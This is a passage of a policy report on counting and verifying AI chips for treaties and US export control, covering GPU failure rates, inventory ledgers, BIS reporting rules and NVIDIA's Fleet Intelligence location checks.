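| Chips already sold | Self-reporting, backed by intelligence | Traced afterward where possible | Declared and gathered within 120 days |
| Response to a failed count | Outside the paper's scope | Questions first, then steadily stronger measures | Explanation within five days, then the governing council |
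| Acceptable shortfall | No number of chips; forbidden runs should take over 100 times longer | No exact number; concerned with thousands of chips | None given |

Scher and Thiergart want verification to make violations many times harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times longer. In a country with a million H100s, that would roughly mean keeping hidden chips below 10,000. This is 1 percent of the total, so about 300 random checks would again be enough.

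Baker and colleagues are concerned with violations that use thousands of chips for several months. Because a violator could combine two smaller offenses, such as hiding some chips and secretly using some declared ones, they suggest halving the threshold for each type of check. If 2,000 chips were enough for a serious violation, inspectors would look for 1,000 missing chips, which would take about 3,000 checks in the same country.

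Detecting a loss of 16 chips, the cluster threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would take about 171,000 checks. No inspectorate could do that by hand every few months. A threshold this low makes sense only with guarded doors, cameras and automatic readouts of every chip, so the draft needs its heavy monitoring. The threshold lets people keep small groups of chips outside monitored sites, but it doesn't excuse a declared site that is five chips short.

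None of the three proposals sets a number of missing chips that an operator may leave unexplained. This is the right choice for a system that counts individual items, but inspectors still need to know what to do when a count does not match the records. For ambiguous findings in general, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors first ask for clarification, then carry out a focused investigation, and then demand more intrusive checks. If doubts remained, inspectors could demand a temporary shutdown of the data center or impose partial penalties. Under this sequence, a shortfall of three chips might end with a corrected shipping record, while an unexplained shortfall of 3,000 might lead to a shutdown.

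Inspectors would also have to decide whom to blame for a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice first. A company that failed to report 500 missing chips before the inspectors arrived would probably become a suspect, whereas reporting them would shift suspicion to someone else.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the case goes to the Executive Council, which can order extra monitoring, demand that the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. Inspectors can enter a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's decision, up to 20 times a year in each country.

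The council's consensus rule is the weak point. Its first two members are the United States and China, and either could block an inspection on its own territory or a ruling against itself. New START gave neither party such a veto over routine inspections. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to rely on their own intelligence as well, and the draft lets any member take "Protective Actions" without the council's prior approval. These can include cyberattacks and military strikes, normally as a last resort after measures such as sanctions. Protective Actions require credible evidence of forbidden AI work, and a few hundred missing chips would be poor evidence of that. If the council were deadlocked, the other side could do little about a failed count except complain, impose sanctions or prepare for far more dangerous action. An automatic right to recount the affected site and stop all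 chip transfers there, without a vote, would give it a safer option.

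## Failures, returns and retirements in working GPU fleets

When inspectors can't find a chip, the operator's easiest explanation is that it broke and went back to the manufacturer. Whether inspectors should believe this depends on how often chips break, which operators rarely publish. Avellar and Grunewald cite a rate of 0.45 percent a year, which comes from one university system where technicians replaced six chips.

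### How often operators replace a chip

In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied Delta, a system that the National Center for Supercomputing Applications runs at the University of Illinois. They followed its 448 A100s, the model before the H100, for 895 days and its 608 H100s for 146 days. They took errors from the system logs and merged identical messages from the same GPU within five seconds to avoid counting one fault many times. This left 16,642 critical errors. In the same period, technicians replaced four A100s that would no longer boot and two H100s with memory faults.

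The yearly replacement rate is the number of replacements divided by chip-years (the number of chips multiplied by the years of observation). The A100s ran for about 1,098 chip-years and the H100s for 243, so six replacements amount to a combined rate of 0.45 percent a year.

Six replacements are too few for a precise estimate. If chips fail independently, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.16 to 0.97 percent, or from 0.1 to 3 percent for the H100s alone. Delta's chips were also lightly used, with average utilization of 51 percent for the A100s and 41 percent for the H100s. A company training a large model would use its chips much more heavily, which might break more of them.

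The rate probably differs between models too. Cui and colleagues found that uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per H100 as per A100, and they suspect the main reason is that each H100 has 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 40. Later chips have even more memory, so inspectors shouldn't assume that an old model's rate applies to a new one.

In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide a second count from a much smaller fleet. They built a cluster from 128 second-hand V100s, a model that NVIDIA released in 2018, and ran it for a year. Of 58 incidents, 50 needed only a reset. In the other eight, they replaced five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. They report an annual device failure rate of 6.25 percent, which is all eight parts divided by 128 GPUs. The rate for GPUs alone was 0.78 percent. That rate may understate how often second-hand GPUs fail, because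 they stress-tested the GPUs and rejected the weak ones before starting.

| Fleet | Events recorded | Chips replaced | Replacements per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, 448 A100s, 895 days | 14,821 critical errors | 4 | 0.36% |
| Delta, 608 H100s, 146 days | 1,821 critical errors | 2 | 0.82% |
| DumpsterCluster, 128 V100s, one year | 58 incidents | 1 | 0.78% |
| Llama 3 training, 16,384 H100s, 54 days | 419 unexpected interruptions | Not reported | Unknown |

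### Why an interruption is not a replacement

The last row is the source of a much higher estimate. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to GPU memory. Shilov, a writer for the technology site Tom's Hardware, extrapolated from these results to an annual failure rate of about 9 percent. The arithmetic is right, since those 220 interruptions in 54 days are equivalent to 1,487 a year, or 9.1 percent of 16,384 chips. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 9,000 failed chips a year instead of 450.

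But Meta counted the times the job stopped, and a job can stop without anyone replacing a chip. All the chips in a training run work in step, so a fault in one can halt the other 16,383, and a reset often clears the fault. One faulty machine can also stop the job repeatedly. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, 37 interruptions from numerical errors came from seven servers.

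*Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, separates those that leave the hardware usable from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. It cites reports from 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures. Many of the remaining failures presumably needed only a reset or a software fix.

A failed GPU can be "replaced" without anyone moving hardware. Salpekar and colleagues describe replacing failed GPUs with a few kept on standby, which are already installed and are given the work by software. They estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes, or about 29,000 a year. An inspector who assumed that each failure meant a chip leaving the site would expect the site to lose 29 percent of its chips annually.

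Meta tracks the right figure, a hardware-swap rate, separately from its training-failure rate, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026). Inspectors should ask for the swap rate and make sure it covers only chips. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a report from IBM of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures requiring vendor repair. That would be 24 to 60 percent a year, but hardware failures can include faults in cables, network cards and power supplies as well as chips.

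### One bad chip can move eight

Technicians sometimes remove a whole tray or server because one chip in it has failed. This is faster than repairing it in place, but it also removes working chips.

*LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run on 480 GPUs in 60 servers, with four more servers in reserve. When hardware failed, the team replaced the whole server with a spare, so one bad chip also took seven good ones out of training. Meta did something similar with servers that keep failing, which *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) calls "lemon nodes". Meta identified 40 of them across two research clusters, 1.2 percent of one and 1.7 percent of the other.

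When a server leaves the training pool but stays in its rack, only its status changes. If the operator ships it out for repair, every chip inside counts as a departure. Suppose 450 chips fail in a year at a 100,000-chip site, each in a different machine. If the operator replaces only the failed chips, 450 chips leave the site. If it replaces whole four-chip trays, 1,800 leave, and if it replaces whole eight-chip servers, 3,600 leave. The failure rate is 0.45 percent in all three cases, but the share of chips that leave ranges from 0.45 to 3.6 percent.

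The repair record therefore needs to list every chip in the outgoing machine and identify the one that failed. It should also list every chip in the incoming machine. If the repaired machine comes back, inspectors can check that it still contains its seven other original chips.

### Titan: 30,000 GPUs in 18,688 positions

The best public example of a large GPU ledger comes from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee operated from 2012 to 2019. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues published its GPU history in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020). According to *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations* (2025), the serial numbers, locations, failure types and life spans came from inventory runs and failure logs. For years, and with no treaty requiring it, a working laboratory was thus able to keep most of the data that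 a chip declaration would need.

Titan also shows how far a fleet can depart from a normal failure rate. It held 18,688 GPUs at a time, but *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) puts the number recorded over its life at more than 30,000, so at least 11,000 must have been installed after the machine was first full. Over nearly seven years, that averages about 9 percent of positions a year, or 20 times Delta's rate. Ostrouchov and colleagues report three rounds of rework, two on the mechanical assembly around the GPUs and one on their circuit boards. These probably account for most of the turnover. An inspector who knew only Delta's rate would have suspected that a large number of GPUs had been diverted.

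*SSH-Net* (2026) reports that researchers studying failures later used a cleaned set of 19,319 Titan GPUs. Cleaning the data is reasonable for estimating how long GPUs last, but inspectors would also need the original records, because they most want to trace the chips that don't fit the pattern.

### A record for each movement

A fleet's ledger has to cover more than failures. The table lists the main events in a chip's life, how each event changes the site's book inventory, and what would prove that the event happened.

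| Event | Change in the book | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Up | Supplier's packing list, carrier's tracking data and the site's receiving report |
| Installation | None | Work order and first software readout at the new position |
| Relocation within the site | None | Work order and readouts before and after |
| Failure | None | Repair ticket and error log for that serial number |
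| Return to vendor (RMA) | Down | Vendor's receipt for that serial number |
| Replacement | Up | Vendor's shipping notice, linking the old and new numbers |
| Tray swapped for one bad chip | Down, then up, by every chip in the tray | Full lists of chips for both trays |
| Storage as a spare | None | Storeroom log and seal number |
| Loan | Down | Agreement with a return date and the borrower's receipt |
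| Lease | None while the chip stays | Contract and the owner's own asset list |
| Resale | Down | Invoice, proof of payment and the buyer's receipt |
| Retirement | None until the chip leaves | Shutdown order and new storage position |
| Destruction | Down | Witness's certificate listing the serial numbers |

Avellar and Grunewald warn that companies can forge documents, so inspectors should prefer evidence that the operator doesn't control. They can examine a chip that is still on site, and for most chips that have left, they can ask another party, such as a vendor, buyer or borrower. Destruction is harder to verify, because there may be no chip left to examine and nobody outside the company who received it.

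A broken chip should stay in the inventory count until it leaves the premises. If a clerk subtracts it when it fails and again when it ships, the count will be one chip too low, and a missing chip somewhere else could go unnoticed.

Renting computing to a customer over the internet doesn't move any chips, so the inventory record stays the same. If a finance company owns the chips and leases them to the data center, the recorded owner changes but the location doesn't. The finance company may collect the chips when the lease ends, which counts as a departure even though nothing was sold. A loan to another laboratory counts as a departure from the first day. Every loan should have a return date, because an open-ended loan would be a convenient way to hide diversion.

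A replacement chip has a new serial number, so the record should link it to the old number to let an inspector follow the position in the rack from one chip to the next. The old number must stay in the registry after the return, because the vendor may repair the chip and send it to another customer. If the registry had deleted the number, a legitimate chip would appear to have no known origin.

### When working chips leave

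Most chips probably leave a fleet for reasons other than failure. Cao and colleagues report that data centers typically retire GPUs about three years after installation, around the end of the warranty. A fleet whose chips are evenly spread in age would then lose a third of them each year, about 74 times Delta's replacement rate.

Other evidence suggests that chips last longer. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traces a popular claim that heavily used chips last three years "at most" to an anonymous Google architect quoted by a pseudonymous investor, probably from a paid interview. Goedecke counters with Google's statement that some of its eight-year-old TPUs were still running at full utilization, and with a February 2026 claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the business had never retired a server with A100s, which NVIDIA introduced in 2020. In Titan's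 best-cooled positions, more than 95 percent of GPUs survived three years.

Chips can therefore last more than three years, and when to retire them is mainly a business decision. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), examines the industry's argument that chips move from training to answering users' queries and then to general scientific computing. A chip might have several owners along the way, and a registry would need an entry for each. However, Princeton CITP points out that newer chips do more work per watt. If a data center can't get more electricity, it may earn more by replacing a working chip than by keeping it.

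Strong demand, however, encourages operators to keep older chips in service. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that the hourly price of a one-year H100 rental rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Analysts quoted by Fortune (2025) argued that a larger number of older chips can often substitute for the newest ones when answering queries. Because prices move this much, inspectors can infer little from a chip's age about whether its retirement is genuine.

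The second-hand price is more useful. Cao and colleagues found these prices in March 2026:

| Chip | Second-hand price | Price when new |
|---|---|---|
| V100, 16 GB | $60 in bulk | $10,000 |
| A100, 40 GB | $1,900 | $12,000 |
| H100 | $18,500 | About $30,000 |

A V100 is worth $60, so operators have little reason to keep one, and inspectors should expect to see them scrapped. If an operator claims to have scrapped a thousand working H100s, worth $18.5 million, inspectors should ask why it didn't sell them.

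Registries can't drop chips just because their owners consider them obsolete. The 128 V100s in Cao and colleagues' cluster have a combined 2,048 gigabytes of memory and can perform 16,000 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. That slightly exceeds the computing threshold of 16 H100s in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and comfortably exceeds the memory threshold. By March 2026, the cluster would have cost about $22,000 to build, less than one new H100. It would use far more electricity for the same work, but a government hiding a small cluster might not mind.

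### One year at a 100,000-chip site

Suppose a site opens the year with 100,000 chips, replaces failures at Delta's rate and renews part of its stock. Its balance for the year might look like this:

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, January 1 | 100,000 |
| Received from suppliers | + 20,000 |
| Failed and returned to the vendor | − 450 |
| Replacements received | + 450 |
| Sold | − 5,000 |
| Transferred to the operator's other sites | − 3,000 |
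| Book inventory, December 31 | 112,000 |
| Physical inventory | 111,940 |
| Shortfall to explain | 60 |

The returns and replacements cancel out in the total but still add 900 entries to the ledger, and the other movements add 28,000 more. Inspectors can check the sales against the buyers' receipts and the transfers against the receiving sites' records.

Counting the chips takes more than one software readout. Cui and colleagues found that Delta's servers were unavailable 0.6 to 0.7 percent of the time. At that rate, about 700 of the 112,000 chips would not respond at any given moment, even if none were missing. The operator would have to restart the unresponsive servers, read them again and open any that still didn't respond. An inspectorate that skipped these steps would start with an apparent shortfall more than ten times the real one.

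After all this, 60 chips are still missing. The inspectors compare serial numbers and reach the following result:

| Explanation | Chips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements still in transit | 30 | Vendor's shipping notice and carrier's tracking data |
| Two eight-chip servers missing from the sales list | 16 | Buyer's receipt, followed by a check of the servers |
| Delivery of one four-chip tray entered twice | 4 | Same serial numbers twice in the receiving log |
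| Unexplained | 10 | None |

The inventory included 30 chips that were still in transit because the clerk routinely recorded replacements as received when the vendor announced their shipment. At 450 replacements a year, 30 chips is about three and a half weeks' supply, which is a plausible delay. A claim of 300 chips in transit would have implied an eight-month backlog. Inspectors can check the explanation by identifying the 30 chips when they arrive.

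Two clerical mistakes explain another 20 chips. Operators buy and sell chips by the tray or server, so one mistake can miscount several chips. One delivery of four chips was recorded twice, which is harmless because the extra four never existed. The other mistake was leaving sold servers out of the records. The buyer's receipt for those servers could be false, so inspectors should see them before closing the case.

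For the ten remaining serial numbers, investigators should compare when and where each chip was last recorded. If all ten disappeared from neighboring positions on the same night, that suggests theft. If they disappeared months apart, each soon after a repair ticket, technicians more likely returned them to the vendor without recording it, and the vendor's records might show where they went.

The new year's opening stock can use the physical count of 111,940, but the serial numbers of the ten missing chips should stay on a separate list until someone finds the chips or proves what happened to them. Otherwise, the operator could remove the ten from its accounts by resetting the opening stock. Next year's balance would then look perfect, and the search would end.

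### When a site reports 3 percent

Because an operator can hide a theft by recording working chips as broken and returned, inspectors need to know how many failures to expect. If 0.45 percent is normal, the 100,000-chip site should report about 450 a year. If it reported 3 percent, or 3,000 chips, it would have to prove 2,550 more departures than expected. That many H100s could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in under four months at 40 percent utilization.

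A high rate warrants questions but doesn't prove diversion. The site may have received a bad batch, which Titan's history suggests can happen. It may be counting all eight chips in each server it sends away, so that a failure rate of 0.45 percent appears as 3.6 percent of the stock. The Delta data are also too limited to rule out a true rate of 3 percent for H100s. Inspectors would have a better baseline if vendors reported returns for every model across all customers. A site with six times the average for the same model and age would then stand out, whatever the average was.

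The quickest check is to compare returns with replacements. A vendor sends a new chip for each one that fails under warranty, so 3,000 returns should bring close to 3,000 replacements. If the site received only 450, the operator must explain why it gave up the other 2,550 chips without getting replacements. The warranties may have expired, which purchase dates would confirm.

Next, inspectors should get receipts for the returned chips directly from the vendor, because an operator that invents failures can also forge paperwork. A useful receipt gives the chip's serial number, its arrival date and the result of the vendor's tests. A computer can match all 3,000 serial numbers in seconds, so inspectors don't need to sample them.

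The operator's error logs are weaker evidence because chips that stay in service also log serious errors. Delta's logs contain almost 16 critical errors per chip on average, but technicians replaced only six chips. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes how ByteDance links measurements from its GPUs to repair tickets. Such a history would be tedious to fake, but a dishonest operator could probably find real errors for many of the chips it wanted to write off. The repair ticket should therefore explain why a reset was not enough, for example because the chip would no longer boot or had run out of spare memory to replace faulty sections.

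Inspectors can also examine the failed chips. A site with 450 failures a year would collect about 110 between quarterly visits, few enough to keep in a locked room. The vendor would have to accept later returns, or inspectors could examine the chips at its repair depot. If 100 of the 3,000 reported failures were false, a random sample of 89 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

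A broken chip is harder to identify than a working one, because attestation doesn't work on a chip that won't run. Four of the six chips that technicians replaced at Delta would not boot. An operator could buy dead chips cheaply, attach the serial numbers of working ones and present them as its own failed chips. Avellar and Grunewald warn about the same trick in their proposal to have owners send selected chips to an embassy. The vendor is best placed to detect it, because it can compare the markings on the package and circuit board with its manufacturing records.

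For chips that nobody will repair, the strongest evidence is destruction witnessed by an inspector. The inspector has to confirm that each one is the declared chip before it is crushed, because the fragments of a genuine H100 and a good replica may look much the same. At two minutes per chip, destroying 450 chips a year would take 15 hours and destroying 3,000 would take 100. A large site could manage either, and the time required would give the operator a good reason to keep its reported failures low.

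The remaining gap is broken chips that the operator sells for parts. These sales leave no vendor receipt and nothing on site to examine, and a skilled buyer might combine several broken boards into a working one. These chips should stay on the seller's books until the buyer has registered them or an inspector has seen them destroyed.

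## US export rules that require chip inventories

US export control is the closest thing to a chip inventory regime now in operation. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and several other countries, so it needs to know whether chips sold to a permitted buyer stay with that buyer. A 2024 rule requires approved foreign data centers to report their chip stocks twice a year. Few data centers, if any, have been subject to it, and most of the government's records show only what exporters shipped.

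### What BIS can check after a sale

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of goods that have both civilian and military uses. An exporter must file shipment details electronically before the goods leave, and BIS and customs officers can see the filing. After delivery, BIS can send officials to the buyer for a post-shipment verification, to confirm that the goods arrived and that the buyer is using them as declared.

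Unlike IAEA inspectors at nuclear sites, BIS officials have no treaty right to enter a foreign data center. They need the buyer's cooperation, and often the host government's. BIS can press buyers to cooperate by refusing licenses to those who turn its officials away.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has too few resources to visit many sites. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, which they think would still leave a gap. They therefore favor checks that exporters or independent auditors could carry out, although BIS has no system for accrediting auditors.

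### The Data Center Validated End User program

*Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (BIS, 2024) created a program for foreign data centers, effective October 2, 2024. An approved operator can receive AI chips at named sites without a separate license for each shipment. To qualify, an operator must describe its owners, customers, security and computing needs, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. Its government must also give the United States assurances about how the technology will be used. Data centers in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, are not eligible.

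An approved operator must then report to BIS twice a year. The rule lists four items, which the operator must include "as appropriate":

| Wording of the rule | What it adds to a chip balance |
|---|---|
| "A record of current inventory of eligible items received" | The closing stock |
| "Dates of when eligible items were received and by whom" | The arrivals |
| "A description of how current compute is being utilized" | Nothing, but it shows what the chips are doing |
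| "A list of current customers with a description of their utilization" | Nothing, but it shows who has access to the chips |

Operators must report on January to June by July 15 and on July to December by January 15. That gives them about 15 days after each period ends, half as long as states get to send the IAEA their nuclear material balances.

Two consecutive reports would give BIS most of the figures for a chip balance. Suppose an operator reports 40,000 chips in June, receives 2,000 more by December and then reports 41,700. The book inventory is 42,000, so 300 chips have left. Operators don't have to list departures, but the rule allows few of them. An operator can move chips within the country only between its own authorized sites, and it needs BIS's permission to send them to another foreign country. Presumably it also needs permission to send failed chips to a foreign repair depot.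 BIS would therefore have good reason to ask about all 300 missing chips.

The rule's main weakness is that it does not mention serial numbers. An operator could apparently comply by reporting a total for each chip model. If it also owned chips bought under ordinary licenses, it could use those to replace missing ones without changing the total. The rule doesn't mention rack positions or broken chips either. BIS could fix these gaps without a new regulation, because it can attach conditions to each approval.

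BIS expected the rule to lead to only about ten license applications. The list of authorized users published with the rule includes companies from an older program for China and India, such as Samsung and SK hynix, but no data center operators. There seems to be no public record of BIS approving a data center operator since. If it has approved none, nobody has had to file the inventory report.

### What the November 2026 rule changed

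The eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, still listed the program in mid-2026, along with a set of guidelines for data centers. The exact terms may have changed since then. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) amends the same part of the regulations and several others. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS never enforced.

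The new interim rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and is open for public comment until January 19, 2027. Exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Chips for companies based in the United States are exempt if the transaction is reported to BIS. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the party that exports or transfers the chips must file this report. The reports will therefore probably describe shipments, like the filings BIS already receives.

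The rule also covers chips that never move, such as those in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents over the internet. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Linked data centers count as one site.

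Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. BIS would need customer records as well as a chip count to enforce the limit, because a site with 10,000 H100s would look the same whether it rented 700 or 7,000 of them to Chinese companies.

### Shipments are not stock

Avellar and Grunewald point out that, outside the data center program, BIS's records show cumulative shipments rather than current inventories. License applications and export filings list quantities and buyers, but the general recordkeeping rules do not require anyone to keep an inventory log. BIS therefore knows how many chips arrived, but not how many have left or how many remain.

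Suppose the filings show that a company in Singapore received 12,000 chips over three years, and officials find 9,500 there. The other 2,500 might be in China, or the company might have returned them to the vendor, moved them to another of its buildings or sold them to a lawful buyer. Without a book inventory to compare with the count, BIS can't tell how many chips are unaccounted for.

Resale widens the gap. NVIDIA sells to server makers, distributors and some end customers, and a few large distributors supply many more small resellers around the world. Foreign resellers also have to obey US export law, but NVIDIA and the server makers aren't liable for what a reseller does unless they know it intends to divert the chips. They aren't allowed to deliberately avoid finding out, and they must ask questions if they see red flags. But after a second sale that looks ordinary, the original exporter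 has little legal reason to keep tracking the chip.

Export limits can also leave chips untracked after they are sold. Under a January 2026 policy in the Federal Register, exporters seeking licenses to sell certain chips to China had to keep total shipments of a product there to no more than half the quantity shipped to US customers. Sales records are enough to check that condition, but they don't show where the chips are a year later.

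Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS extend its recordkeeping rules to inventories, as it did for the data center program. This small regulatory change would have a large effect, particularly if BIS also required serial numbers. Until then, a visit can still expose a large theft. Each H100 needs 1.5 kilowatts, including the servers and cooling, so a building with a 1-megawatt supply can run fewer than 700. If filings show that it received 10,000, officials can tell that something is wrong even without an inventory.

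### The proposed inspection, step by step

Avellar and Grunewald set out a procedure that BIS officials or accredited auditors could follow:

1. The company sends its documents in advance. Besides the inventory list, rack map and shipping logs, these include the export license, the end-use statement, and the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors.
2. On arrival, the inspectors check those people's credentials. The Super Micro case, in which one defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection, shows why.
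3. The inspectors compare the number of chips with the number reported to BIS and read the serial numbers of a random sample. They also review the rack-level equipment records, test whether the machines work and look for signs that someone has tampered with the labels.
4. They take photographs with the time and location embedded, save screenshots of the matching inventory records, and upload both to a BIS database.
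5. They write a report listing the serial numbers they verified, any discrepancies, the company's explanations and any recommended follow-up.

The procedure doesn't set a sample size or say how inspectors would draw the sample, so BIS would need rules for both.

Requesting documents first works for a scheduled visit, but it would warn the company before an unannounced one, which Avellar and Grunewald would also allow. BIS could avoid this by having companies file their inventories regularly, so that inspectors already have a recent list when they arrive.

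Reading a sample of serial numbers suits export control better than it would suit a treaty, because BIS mainly wants to know whether exported chips have left the declared data center. BIS would still benefit from checking a few chips that are not on the inventory, because someone may have diverted them from another buyer.

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective but consider it too expensive for routine use. They rate a cheaper alternative, the video walkthrough, as moderately effective. An employee carries a camera through the data center while an auditor gives directions. The auditor might ask the employee to open a particular rack or hold up a code, which makes a prerecorded or AI-generated video harder to use. But the employee still controls what happens outside the frame, and the auditor can't easily test over video whether a label has been moved.

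### Sending chips to an embassy

Avellar and Grunewald suggest random return requests as an alternative to site visits. Owners would have 24 to 48 hours to send randomly chosen chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. They would have to use an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL, so that the tracking record showed where the package came from. Staff would check each chip against the export and inventory records and send it back. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation or a site visit.

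The method covers chips in storerooms as well as those in working servers. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden on owners would be small, because data centers already swap out failed chips. The burden depends on the number of requests. At the replacement rate they cite, a site with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year. Ten requests would add about 2 percent to that work, but the 300 needed to detect a 1 percent loss reliably would add two-thirds.

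BIS could reduce the disruption by lending the owner a spare chip while the original was away. The loan would complicate the records, because each request would create four ledger entries, for the original leaving, the spare arriving, the spare leaving and the original returning. Newer hardware is also harder to send, because two GPUs share a board in a Vera Rubin rack and a request for one would probably take both out of service.

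The deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country, but 48 hours is long enough to bring one back from abroad. A flight from southern China to Singapore takes about four hours, so a smuggler could have a courier carry one chip back by hand and give it to FedEx in Singapore. Ten requests spread over a year would require ten trips, which would cost little compared with the value of 1,000 diverted chips. BIS should therefore send many requests to the same owner on the same day and use the 24-hour limit.

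The larger obstacle is that BIS has no central registry of chips and their owners to draw the sample from. A complete registry would depend on foreign resellers and governments that may not cooperate. The embassies would also need secure storage and staff who could recognize a replica or a swapped label. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. They rate the method's effectiveness as high, which seems optimistic until the registry exists.

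### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA already has software that does part of this work without moving any chips. Fleet Intelligence monitors the health of a customer's GPUs, checks their integrity, and lets the customer prove their identity and location. The records feed into BIS audits. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported in May that the software was generally available at no cost.

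NVIDIA first tied the software to its partner program. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official partners. On November 30, NVIDIA announced that it would make the software mandatory for all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*). NVIDIA also said it would apply the new remote-access rules worldwide and keep checking customers' sites after shipment.

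A supplier set this requirement, and it doesn't cover foreign buyers that aren't neoclouds, such as a bank or university that runs its own GPUs. NVIDIA says the software covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. For comparison, 100,000 is at most 7 percent of the H100s that NVIDIA was expected to ship in 2024 alone.

The software estimates a chip's location from server data and the delay in the server's communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The delay sets an upper limit on distance. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore with a round trip of 5 milliseconds can be at most about 500 kilometers away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

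A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is not in China, but a slow reply proves little because the chip might be in Singapore on a poor connection. The method also can't reliably distinguish Singapore from neighboring parts of Malaysia. Avellar and Grunewald warn that owners could add delay to hide a chip's location, use private fiber to make the chip seem closer than it is, or take over one of the reference servers. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could also have another computer reply in its place.

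A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would direct the Commerce Department to require location checks on exported AI chips, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, but it does not appear to have become law. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

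### A software roll-call and a physical count

Fleet Intelligence works like a roll-call, in which each running chip answers for itself. It has different strengths from a count on the floor:

| | Software roll-call | On-site inspection | Return request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Continuous | Occasional | Occasional, at short notice |
| Cost per chip | Very low | High | High |
| Chips in boxes or switched off | Cannot answer | Inspectors can count them | Included if the registry lists them |
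| Who runs it | NVIDIA | BIS or an auditor | BIS or an auditor |
| Likely way to cheat | Never enroll the chip, or copy its key | Replicas with false labels | Bring the chip back in time |

Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of reference servers, plus less than $1 million to develop the chip software. For a million chips, that would be at most about $14 per chip in the first year. An inspector would need ten minutes per chip at each visit.

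But a roll-call misses chips in shipping crates and warehouses, where diversion is easiest, because they can't respond. A thief can then keep a stolen chip off the network or never register it, and NVIDIA wouldn't notice unless it compared the chips enrolled with the chips it had sold. The list of chips expected to respond therefore has to come from sales records, including resales, which brings back the problem of missing inventories.

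Chips also commonly stop responding in fleets whose owners follow the rules. At Delta's rate of downtime, up to 700 of 100,000 chips would be unresponsive at any given moment, though most should be back within days. BIS could ignore short gaps and require the owner to account for any chip that stayed unresponsive for more than a week or two. If 200 chips remained unresponsive, inspectors could look for all of them in about 33 hours and test a random sample of the others. This would be a much better use of their time than sampling the whole site without considering which chips had responded.

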